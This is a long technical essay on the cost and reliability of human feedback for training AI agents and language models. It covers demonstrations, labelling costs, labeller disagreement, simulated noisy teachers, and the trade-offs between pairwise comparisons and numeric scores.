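| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

Contractors wrote most of the demonstration prompts because customers of the original GPT-3 model rarely sent it plain instructions. Once an early InstructGPT model was available, customers supplied most of the prompts.

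The 12,725 demonstrations required less writing than one might expect. The contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from it by selecting different examples. The answers were also short. For contractors' own prompts, the average answer was 38 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and half had 18 or fewer. For customers' prompts, the average was 88.

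Ranking produced far more data than demonstration. People ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,207 prompts yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Most of the ranked answers came from models already trained on the demonstrations, so the demonstrations also improved the answers people had to compare.

### Demonstrations written by models

According to reports on recent open models, other models now produce many of the demonstrations. *K2-Horizon* (2026) generated its examples mainly with two existing models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. It first trained on all the examples, including those with wrong results, and then repeated only the correct ones. For three of the trained models, this stage came after reinforcement learning, so it wasn't meant only to give the agent a start. *Motif 3* (2026) relies mainly on existing training datasets,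 supplemented with collected and synthetic examples.

The examples have also become much longer. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a model for office work, used about 15,000 trajectories averaging 26,900 tokens each. The total of 403 million tokens is around 650 times the length of all the InstructGPT demonstrations. Having people produce that much by hand would be very expensive.

Models can also provide demonstrations in place of people with specialised knowledge. For *EHR-Complex* (2026), a test of medical agents, researchers trained two models on 6,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.5 to answer clinical questions from patient databases. An attempt counted as successful only if its final answer exactly matched the verified one. In *ZipRL* (2026), GPT-4o attempted 3,000 search questions, and 1,155 attempts passed the checks for correctness and format. Discarding more than half of the demonstrations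 is practical when a model writes them, but someone still has to supply the correct answers.

People still help produce training examples when models generate the drafts. For *Kimi K2.5*, the Kimi Team (2026) combined candidate answers from earlier models with human annotation and several stages of checking. A model that learns from Kimi K2.5's attempts, as in EHR-Complex, therefore benefits indirectly from that human work. For *Pangu Embedded* (2025), people helped refine tens of thousands of generated reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach in which people edit a model's draft instead of writing each example themselves.

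More human demonstrations aren't always better, either. When the Kimi Team needed a starting point for training their model to use tools on images, they found that visual examples designed by people made it generalise worse than text examples alone. They suspect that text examples were enough because the model had already learned from text and images together, and that good visual examples were too scarce.

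This evidence does not establish what the leading closed laboratories do. But developers of a new language model now have options besides paying experts to write thousands of answers or starting with none.

### Starting without demonstrations

A stronger model can only demonstrate tasks that it can already do. Other methods avoid demonstrations by using different information.

One approach is to turn existing writing into examples. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a procedure that makes billions of question-and-answer pairs from ordinary documents. It needs a very large collection of human writing and about 18 million templates based on real users' queries. This works for language models, but no comparable archive exists for training a robot arm.

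Data from related tasks can also help. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a model learns from preferences on many tasks and then adapts to new ones, without anyone labelling the best actions. But the training data already contained some competent behaviour. In one environment, part of this behaviour came from a policy that took the optimal actions some of the time. In another, it came from saved versions of an agent at different stages of ordinary reinforcement learning. Someone starting with only random behaviour would not have this advantage.

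When the agent can already behave usefully but nothing is known about a new user, the missing information can come from other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too. The system learns such patterns from other users' complete preference profiles, then chooses a few questions to ask the new user and predicts the answers to the rest. This can't help the robot find the door, because knowing that everyone prefers an open door doesn't make the robot more likely to open it.

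A preference model can also be trained on unlabelled data before the first question, as in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025). This only helps if patterns in the data are related to what people prefer. The closest equivalent for agents is to practise varied behaviour before anyone is asked to compare it, as in the PEBBLE method. This reduces the number of early questions but requires more interaction with the environment.

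## What it takes a person to judge a comparison

A person must answer an agent's preference queries whether the agent starts from a demonstration or from random behaviour. How hard this is depends first on what the person compares. Wirth and colleagues distinguish preferences between actions, between states (the situations an agent can be in) and between trajectories.

In chess, an action preference answers a question such as "in this position, should White castle or take the pawn?" To answer it well, a person has to know how the game is likely to go after each move. The algorithm's task is then easy, because it plays the preferred move and only has to generalise to positions that nobody has judged. A state preference is a judgement about which of two positions is better. This is slightly easier for the person, who still has to foresee how play will continue but no longer has to compare individual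 moves. The algorithm, however, now needs a model of which moves lead to which positions before it can turn the answers into a policy. Trajectory preferences are the least demanding for the person, since anyone who knows the rules can see which of two finished games White won. But if White won in 40 moves, the algorithm has to work out which of those moves contributed to the win.

If the person were asked only about immediate results, they wouldn't have to predict what happens later, but their answers would be hard to use. Knowing that a capture in chess gains a pawn now doesn't show whether the pawn is worth a weaker king later. Wirth and colleagues describe a method in which a given policy continues from each action and the expert compares the results. The expert no longer has to predict anything, but the agent has to generate extra experience for every question.

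The short clips that Christiano and colleagues used often stop before the outcome is clear, so the person judging them may have to guess whether a stumbling robot will recover. A person judging a language model's answer sees all of it, but the text doesn't show the consequences of bad legal advice or faulty code, and foreseeing them takes knowledge of the field.

### The cost of a usable label

The price of a label includes more than the moment of choosing. The person has to watch or read the material and may have to wait for the next question. A task that needs specialist knowledge raises the hourly rate. If people disagree, several of them may have to judge the same pair, and some judgments fail quality checks. A simple formula combines these costs:

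$$C = \frac{w\,t\,k\,(1+q)}{u} + \frac{F}{N}$$

Here w is hourly pay and t is the time per judgment in hours, including reading and paid waiting. An average of k people judge each pair, q is the extra fraction of judgments made only for checking, and u is the fraction of ordinary judgments that pass the checks. F is the fixed cost of writing instructions and training people, spread over N usable labels.

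The table shows this calculation for two cases. The time for the clip is calculated from Ibarz and colleagues' rate of 750 labels an hour, and the other values are illustrative. In the expert case, two people judge every pair, and a third decides the 28% of pairs on which they disagree.

| | Two-second clip | Long expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, w | $15 | $200 |
| Time per judgment, t | 4.8 seconds | 7 minutes |
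| People per pair, k | 1 | 2.28 |
| Extra judgments for checking, q | 10% | 10% |
| Judgments kept, u | 90% | 90% |
| Instructions and training, F | $50 | $5,000 |
| Usable labels, N | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost per usable label, C | 3.4 cents | $70 |

An expert label costs about 2,000 times as much as a clip label. Higher pay accounts for a factor of 13 and longer judging time for a factor of nearly 90. The 5,000 clip labels cost about $170 in total, and the 1,000 expert labels cost about $70,000.

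When a comparison is quick to judge, waiting for it can take longer than judging it. With a 45-second wait for each question, as in Bıyık and colleagues' robot study, the clip label would cost 26 cents instead of 3.4. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore consider it key that the agent can keep training while its questions are unanswered, and that the person doesn't have to be there continuously.

Discarded work can also change which workers are cheapest. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, which isn't a preference task but has the same kinds of cost. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay all of them but kept only some of their work (about 44%, judging by the costs), so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students cost more per example ($68.75 per 100) but less per usable one. Per 100 correct answers,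 the crowdworkers were again cheaper, at $59.82 against $85.13.

### Quality control in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected labels for a language model by having people compare summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries were at most 48 tokens long. The dataset's 64,832 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison.

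Labellers first read each summary without seeing the post and wrote down what they understood it to mean, because this exposed ambiguities they would otherwise have missed. They then compared the summaries and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale.

The researchers took so much care because labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' earlier project had judged quality differently from the researchers. This time the researchers did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions. New labellers went through paid training and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. The count of labeller hours excludes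 all of this researcher time.

Pairs of labellers agreed on only 72% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, but discussion takes several people's time for each label.

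Many of these disagreements are not careless mistakes. In one post, a woman worried about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and about her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but attributed to her a doubt she hadn't expressed. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

Asking three people and taking the majority answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, at three times the cost. If labellers had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, the majority would have agreed with the researchers about 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that labellers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs, and adding more labellers doesn't remove disagreements they share.

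The team usually bought one label per pair and spent the money on more pairs. Progress this way was also slow, with each doubling of the number of comparisons raising the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Throwing out doubtful labels generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still helped, and excluding the labellers who agreed least with others brought no improvement.

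### Reading takes most of the time

A comparison takes less time than a demonstration, but the person has to read the same material for both. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Including reading, a summary took about 6.5 minutes and a comparison about 4. The researchers typically asked for three comparisons per passage, which cut the reading time to about 0.8 minutes per comparison and the total to about 2.3.

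Measurements of response times are scarce because the standard preference datasets for language models don't record them, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026). In recent studies that did record them, response times ranged from under a minute to half an hour.

At the quick end, annotators in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) took 45 seconds to make a simple choice between two answers. Each had first trained for two hours and practised on 100 examples. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged chatbot conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness. A judgment took just under a minute on average, excluding long pauses, and explaining the reasons aloud afterwards took about five minutes more.

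Longer texts take much more time to compare. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. Marking the good and bad passages added only 36 seconds, probably because the annotators had already read both answers closely. The ten physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) took about 30 minutes to compare each pair of medical answers and check them against detailed criteria.

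People also work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The fastest annotator's median was 108 seconds per pair and the slowest's was 418. The study found no erratic rushing over the 60 pairs, but a steady pace doesn't guarantee careful reading. Finishing about 1,000 words in 108 seconds means reading more than 550 words a minute, roughly twice a normal reading speed, and leaves no time for the ratings.

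### When people disagree with themselves

Even the same person may judge a comparison differently the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers from an assistant that stores facts about its users. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete answers or other irregularities. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

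Choices that people had originally called "slightly better" were less consistent than those they had called "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. This makes the labels more consistent, but it leaves fewer of them and excludes the close cases, where guidance would help a model most.

Random inconsistency would average out over enough labels, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much of the inconsistency is systematic, because people often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot, influenced by how the question is put. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Stiennon and colleagues had gained nothing by removing weaker labellers, but they were asking about summaries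 and could at least explain what they wanted. On questions of value, collecting more labels doesn't settle whose answers should count, which is part of deciding what the model should learn.

Fatigue limits how many good judgments one person can make in a day. In the fuzzy-set study, quality fell over long sessions, and it fell more when annotators made plain choices than when they could express hesitation. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), in which annotators looked for contradictions between scientific reviews, capped work at six hours a day. At 30 to 40 minutes per pair of reviews, that allows 9 to 12 pairs.

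### What experts cost

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 1,530 pairwise comparisons of legal texts written by language models, and scored such texts against a list of criteria 1,539 times. The work took about 242 hours, or just under five minutes per judgment. This is a slight underestimate because it leaves out 56 records of more than 30 minutes. The researchers valued the time of lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through the data company Snorkel AI at $125. The total was $48,500, or about $200 an hour and $16 per judgment, before any second opinions.

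Rates elsewhere vary widely. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In China, *LexPilot* (2026) paid $15 an hour to reviewers with master's degrees in law and $7 to undergraduates. ProMedical paid its physicians $4 per comparison, which it considered well above the usual rate for annotating text, but at half an hour per comparison that is only $8 an hour. At the attorneys' advertised rate, a half-hour comparison would cost $200. These figures mix advertised rates, actual payments and estimates of what people's time is worth, so they don't establish a market price, but they partly explain the interest in having AI models do the labelling.

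### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Most experiments with robots avoid these costs by using a simulated teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of tests with more realistic teachers. They start from a Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}}, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

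Here r_t is the true reward at step t of a clip with H steps. The teacher answers at random if β is 0 and always prefers the higher total if β is very large. If γ is below 1, early steps count for less than late ones. Lee and colleagues compare a perfect teacher with five others, each with one change:

- The stochastic teacher has β = 1, so it often picks the worse of two similar clips.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
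- The skipping teacher gives no answer if both clips are poor, meaning that each earns less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over that many steps.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the two totals differ by less than this same amount.
- The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, and the other was PEBBLE, which begins with a practice phase. Both did fairly well when the teacher skipped questions or declared ties, but often did badly when it gave wrong answers. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, published figures for PEBBLE with most of the same teachers:

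| Teacher | Score on Walker (maximum 1,000) | Success on Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 100% |
| Declares ties | 931 | 100% |
| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 100% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 99.8% |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 749 | 93% |
| Wrong 30% of the time, with twice as many labels | 431 | 22% |

Making 10% of the answers wrong lowered the Walker score by about 15%, and making 30% wrong halved it despite the extra labels. Walker scores vary a good deal between runs, so the small advantage of skips and ties there may be due to chance. But Lee and colleagues found that skips and ties also beat perfect answers on Quadruped, a harder walking task. A perfect teacher always names a winner, even if both clips are equally useless, so the reward model has to fit a distinction that hardly matters.

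Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to cope with wrong labels. It ignores labels that differ greatly from the reward model's predictions, and reverses those that differ most. With 500 labels on Walker, its score still fell from 909 to 493 as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, and doubling the labels raised it only to 741. Someone who saves money by hiring less accurate labellers may therefore have to buy many more labels.

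Real people can be wrong more often than any of these teachers. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward written by experts. RIME still learned repeated backflips from 100 of these labels, while PEBBLE did much worse. Some of the disagreements may have been differences of taste rather than errors. OpenAI's hand-coded reward produced a less elegant backflip than human feedback did, which suggests that an expert's reward doesn't always capture what people prefer.

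### Why perfect teachers understate the human cost

A simulated teacher makes it easy to overlook how long labelling would take a person. The Button Press experiments, in which a robot arm learns to press a button, used 10,000 labels when few were wrong and 20,000 when many were. At 750 labels an hour, a person would need almost 27 hours to provide 20,000. A simulated teacher can also tell apart two clips whose rewards differ by a fraction of a point, which may look identical to a person.

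A perfect teacher also judges clips by adding up their reward, exactly as the reward model assumes, but people may not. In a study with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The screen even showed each clip's total reward to help with close calls. Similarly, the eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to clips with nearly equal rewards.

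Policies trained on human labels aren't always much worse than those trained on simulated ones. In the same rating study, the difference was small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two kinds of label on seven robot datasets, and the average score fell from 78.6 to 75.5 with human labels. Most of the loss came from a walking robot, whose score fell from 108 to 91 on one dataset, while a hopping robot did slightly better with human labels. These results suggest that, on some tasks, experiments with simulated teachers can indicate final performance fairly well, although they don't measure the hours, pay and discarded work that human labelling involves.

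Modern methods need 500 or more answers per task, which Akrour (2024) calls unrealistic in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on simulated users. Christiano and colleagues used real people but divided the work among several contractors. Akrour objects that this defeats the purpose if the agent is meant to learn what one particular person wants.

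Whether 500 answers is too many depends on how long each one takes. Many people would spend 40 minutes judging short clips for a robot they use every day. In Akrour's farming project, a program decides when to plant and how much to water and fertilise, and each farmer may weigh the results differently. If a farmer needed two minutes to compare two plans for a season, 500 answers would take almost 17 hours.

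## What one comparison reveals, compared with a numeric score

Whether 500 answers is a lot also depends on how much information each one carries. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, as much as a fair coin toss. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible answers and can carry up to 6.7 bits, so one perfect score would carry more information than six perfect comparisons.

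Both figures are upper limits. If 99.75% of people would pick the same clip, asking one more person yields only about 0.025 bits of information. A numeric score is also less informative when the person giving it is inconsistent. If someone gives a clip 40 points on Monday and 70 on Tuesday, most of the score's apparent precision is noise.

### Estimating a reward gap

The Bradley-Terry model makes it possible to calculate how consistent scores have to be. Suppose many people compare the same two clips, whose rewards differ by D. Each person picks the better clip with probability s(D) = 1/(1 + e^−D). After n answers, the share of votes for the better clip estimates s(D) with a standard error of √(s(1−s)/n). Dividing this by the slope of the curve, which also happens to be s(1−s), gives the standard error of the estimated gap:

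$$\text{SE}(D) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\, s(D)\,(1 - s(D))}}$$

Each answer provides Fisher information about the gap equal to s(D)(1−s(D)), which isn't measured in bits. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes 4/[s(D)(1−s(D))] answers.

If people instead score both clips, and each score has independent noise with standard deviation v in the same units as the reward, the difference between the two scores has a variance of 2v². A standard error of 0.5 therefore requires 8v² pairs of scores. Setting 8v² equal to the number of comparisons required gives the value of v above which fewer comparisons than pairs of scores are needed.

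| Gap D | Chance of picking the better clip | Information per answer | Comparisons needed | Comparisons do better if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 226 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 1,620 | 14.2 |

Fairly modest noise in the scores is enough to favour comparisons when two clips are similar. For clips 6 apart, the noise must be more than twice the gap. The last column sets one comparison against two scores. If a comparison takes no longer than a single score, the noise thresholds fall to 1.0, 1.5, 3.8 and 10.1.

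Comparisons measure large gaps between clips poorly because the logistic curve flattens out. Nearly everyone picks the better clip, so the estimate of the gap depends on the few votes for the worse one. At a gap of 6, about four of 1,620 answers go to the worse clip. Three such votes would give an estimate of 6.3, and five would give 5.8.

Careless answers make large gaps much harder to measure. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the number of answers needed rises from 16 to 20 at a gap of 0, but from 1,620 to about 40,000 at a gap of 6. The increase is so large at a gap of 6 because most votes for the worse clip are accidents.

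A gap of 6 between two clips takes fewer answers to measure if intermediate clips split it into three gaps of 2. Measuring all three precisely enough takes about 340 answers in total, instead of 1,620 for comparing the two clips directly. A reward model can benefit from such chains because all the labels train the same network. Some algorithms also choose their comparisons to avoid pairs so far apart that nearly every answer is the same.

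### Ranking is easier than measuring

An agent may only need to identify the better of two behaviours. At a gap of 6, a single answer is right 99.75% of the time, although measuring the gap takes 1,620 answers. At a gap of 2, the majority of three answers is right 96% of the time. Close pairs are harder to rank, and at a gap of 0.5 it takes about 43 answers to be right 95% of the time. But choosing the worse of two nearly equal behaviours does little harm.

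Ranking isn't enough when the results of an action vary. Singh (2021), in *Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, compares a behaviour that earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise with one that always earns 0.1. Someone who compares individual results without error will prefer the second behaviour 60% of the time, even though the first earns four times as much on average, a difference that averaging numeric scores would reveal.

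When each policy's reward varies, comparisons between policies can even form a cycle. Suppose policy A earns 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B earns 1, 6 or 8, and C earns 3, 5 or 7. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. All three average 5. The guarantees that Singh describes therefore assume that a policy with a higher average reward also wins more of its comparisons.

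### How noisy people's scores are

Scores for two items also show which is higher, but Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that this makes scores at least as good as comparisons only if people compare two items by first scoring each one in their heads. They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare pairs. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

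The table gives the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their error is the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
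| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing gave fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks, but the difference was large only for circles and piano notes. For taglines, which are probably the closest to judging a chatbot's answers, scoring did slightly better. In the 2014 version, comparing did better in all seven tasks, and the error for scored distances was 46%, compared with 20% in the revision. The times don't show that one comparison is quicker than one score, because they are for whole tasks and workers who compared pairs may have had fewer answers to enter.

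These error rates are for single answers, but for three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers to estimate the true values. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error than numeric answers for distances (0.168 against 0.330), a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and about the same for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). They also gave a more accurate ordering of the items in all three tasks, including spelling, which fits the idea that ranking is easier than measuring.

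Would scores catch up if people gave more of them? Shah and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, they wouldn't. With d items and n scores spread evenly over them, the average squared error per item is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2\, d}{n}$$

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. The best possible error from n comparisons also shrinks in proportion to d/n, multiplied by the variance of the noise in comparisons and a factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Doubling the number of answers halves both errors, so whichever method is ahead stays ahead. This assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent between answers, and that there are enough answers for the formulas to apply.

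The theorem doesn't determine where the crossover lies. If the true values range from −1 to 1 and the noise in comparisons has a standard deviation of 1, the 2014 bounds put the multiplying factor between 0.00002 and 10,000. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend first collecting a few answers of each kind to questions with known answers, to see which kind is noisier.

### Scores that are wrong in a consistent way

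Averaging many scores reduces random noise, but it may not remove a rater's tendency to score high or low. If one person's scores average 4 out of 10 and another's average 7, a clip's score depends partly on who rated it. A comparison removes this difference because the same person judges both clips at the same moment. It also removes the effect of a rater becoming stricter during the day.

In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) analyse a different kind of bias, in which people stretch or compress the scale. They study learning from a fixed set of ratings to make single decisions with no later consequences. They assume that the bias never reverses the order of two actions on average and that the noise is symmetric.

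In the paper's main example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people report the square of the reward plus noise. Two poor actions worth 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and is harder to detect through the noise. With n ratings, the loss from choosing wrong actions can fall as slowly as n^(−1/4), in which case halving it takes 16 times as many ratings. With n comparisons, the loss falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes at most 4 times as many comparisons.

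But this result assumes that only the ratings are biased and that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model for the true reward. When Ji and colleagues applied the same bias to both, comparisons lost their advantage. For a choice between two actions, they show that ratings need fewer answers than comparisons whenever the variance of the rating noise is at most 4.

That threshold seems to favor ratings too much. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that level, two ratings would rank the best possible action above the worst 64% of the time, while one comparison would do so 73% of the time. A direct calculation shows that the two methods are equally accurate at a standard deviation of about 1, which is consistent with the earlier break-even point for close pairs.

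Comparisons have no built-in mathematical advantage over numeric scores, so they do better only if people make them with less bias or noise. Ji and colleagues infer that people do from the success of preference learning in practice. The Mechanical Turk experiments provide more direct evidence, which is much stronger for some tasks than for others.

### Using both

Someone who needs numbers can collect a few scores and use comparisons for the rest. *Regression with Comparisons* (Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) studies this for predicting a quantity from several features, such as the price of a holiday rental from its size and location. The method ranks a large collection of items by comparison, obtains numeric labels for a few of them, and adjusts those labels so that they never contradict the ranking. Each unlabelled item then takes the value of the nearest labelled item below it in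 the ranking.

With m labels and d features, the squared error from labels alone shrinks like m^(−2/(d+2)) for a function that changes at a limited rate but can otherwise have any shape. With a perfect ranking of n items as well, the error is about

$$m^{-2/3} + n^{-2/d}$$

With a ranking, the number of labels needed doesn't depend on the number of features. Suppose there are four features and the target error is 0.01 from each source. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning from labels alone would take a million labels, while learning with a ranking would take 1,000 labels and 10,000 ranked items. Sorting 10,000 items takes at least 118,000 error-free comparisons, but the total number of labels and comparisons is still much smaller.

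The saving is also large if the quantity is a weighted sum of the features and the algorithm can choose its questions. With 50 features, the same calculation from the formulas gives about 5,000 labels without comparisons, or 100 labels with 230 comparisons. In an experiment with Airbnb listings, Xu and colleagues found that combining labels and comparisons predicted prices significantly better than labels alone for the same amount of workers' time.

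Xu and colleagues assume only that each comparison is more likely right than wrong, and under that assumption no number of comparisons can recover the scores. Under Bradley-Terry, a 73% majority indicates a smaller gap than a 98% majority, but if people might be equally reliable at every gap, the size of the majority can't be used to estimate the gap. At least a few scores are then needed to set the scale. Singh summarizes this line of work as showing that comparisons are enough to find the best option, and that for predicting values they greatly reduce the number of scores needed, provided the comparisons are no noisier than the scores.

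### When the strength of a preference matters

Finding the best option can require measuring how much better one answer is than another, if improving one thing makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two language models answering three prompts. On one prompt, model A avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Model B answers the other two prompts slightly better, and each improvement is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall.

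No algorithm that is told only which of two answers is better for each prompt can always find the best model. The proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model better on one prompt. Two developers want different models because each cares more about a different prompt. But they agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they provide identical labels. Any algorithm must therefore give them both the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

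This proof assumes that choices are free of noise. If people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of each choice would reveal the gap. Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets usually have a single label per pair. They also argue that frequency doesn't measure how much an improvement matters, since almost everyone prefers answers without spelling mistakes and answers without dangerous medical advice, though these improvements aren't equally important. A reward model can partly make up for having single labels by learning from many similar pairs, but no number of choices shows how much people care.

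One way to measure how strongly a person prefers one answer to another is to ask how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. In one study, five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. The money was hypothetical, and the researchers rescaled each labeller's amounts to make them comparable.

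The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on numeric amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for direct preference optimization, which trains on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts picked the preferred model 92% of the time.

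In a simulation with exact reward gaps, training on the gaps achieved more after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after 14,000. People can't supply exact gaps, and the results with real labels were weaker. On new pairs, both methods produced the preferred answer only about 51% of the time. When the pairs were weighted by the size of the preference, training on gaps scored 57% and training on choices 53%. On style, training on choices did better, with 67% against 56%. Using the size of the preference therefore seems to have shifted effort towards the important cases without making the model much better at predicting choices.

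### Training agents on scores

For training agents, scores are better than comparisons if they lead to better behaviour for the same human effort. When Christiano and colleagues replaced comparisons with exact scores from a program, their robots did worse, but later methods use scores differently, so this result may not apply to them.

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people taught simulated robots for 30 minutes with ratings and 30 minutes with comparisons, in random order. They gave about 14.0 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. They found ratings less demanding, although they liked the two methods equally. Agents trained on ratings did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons.

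The ratings in this study were either "good" or "bad", so each one, like a comparison, carried at most one bit. Participants could give more ratings than comparisons because each rating required watching one clip instead of two. Comparing was faster when measured in clips, at 17.4 a minute. Having only two options may also explain why rating was quick here while scoring was slow on Mechanical Turk, where workers had to come up with an exact number.

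Even a simple good-or-bad rating can show that both clips are poor, whereas a comparison only shows which is better. Finer scales can add more information, up to a point. When one of White and colleagues' team gave the ratings, three to seven levels worked better than two or eight, though each number of levels was tested in only three runs. They suggest that people find it hard to give each level a consistent meaning when there are many.

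The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* uses ratings only to put clips in order. At each training step, it takes one clip from every rating level, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalises any departure from the order of the ratings. With simulated teachers and equal numbers of answers, it learned significantly faster than one rating method and three preference methods on three of six robot tasks, and reached higher final scores on four. However, the simulated ratings had no noise. The human participants chose scales with 4 to 12 levels and reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave no comparisons, so the study can't show whether ratings or comparisons are better when people provide them.

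In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a teacher scored whole episodes from 0 to 10 while the agent was training. The system converts these scores into comparisons. Every scored episode can be paired with every other, so 300 scores give 44,850 pairs. These pairs hold less information than 44,850 separate answers could, because 300 scores in half-point steps contain at most about 1,300 bits. The system also treats larger differences as more certain, at 94% for one point and 99% for five points.

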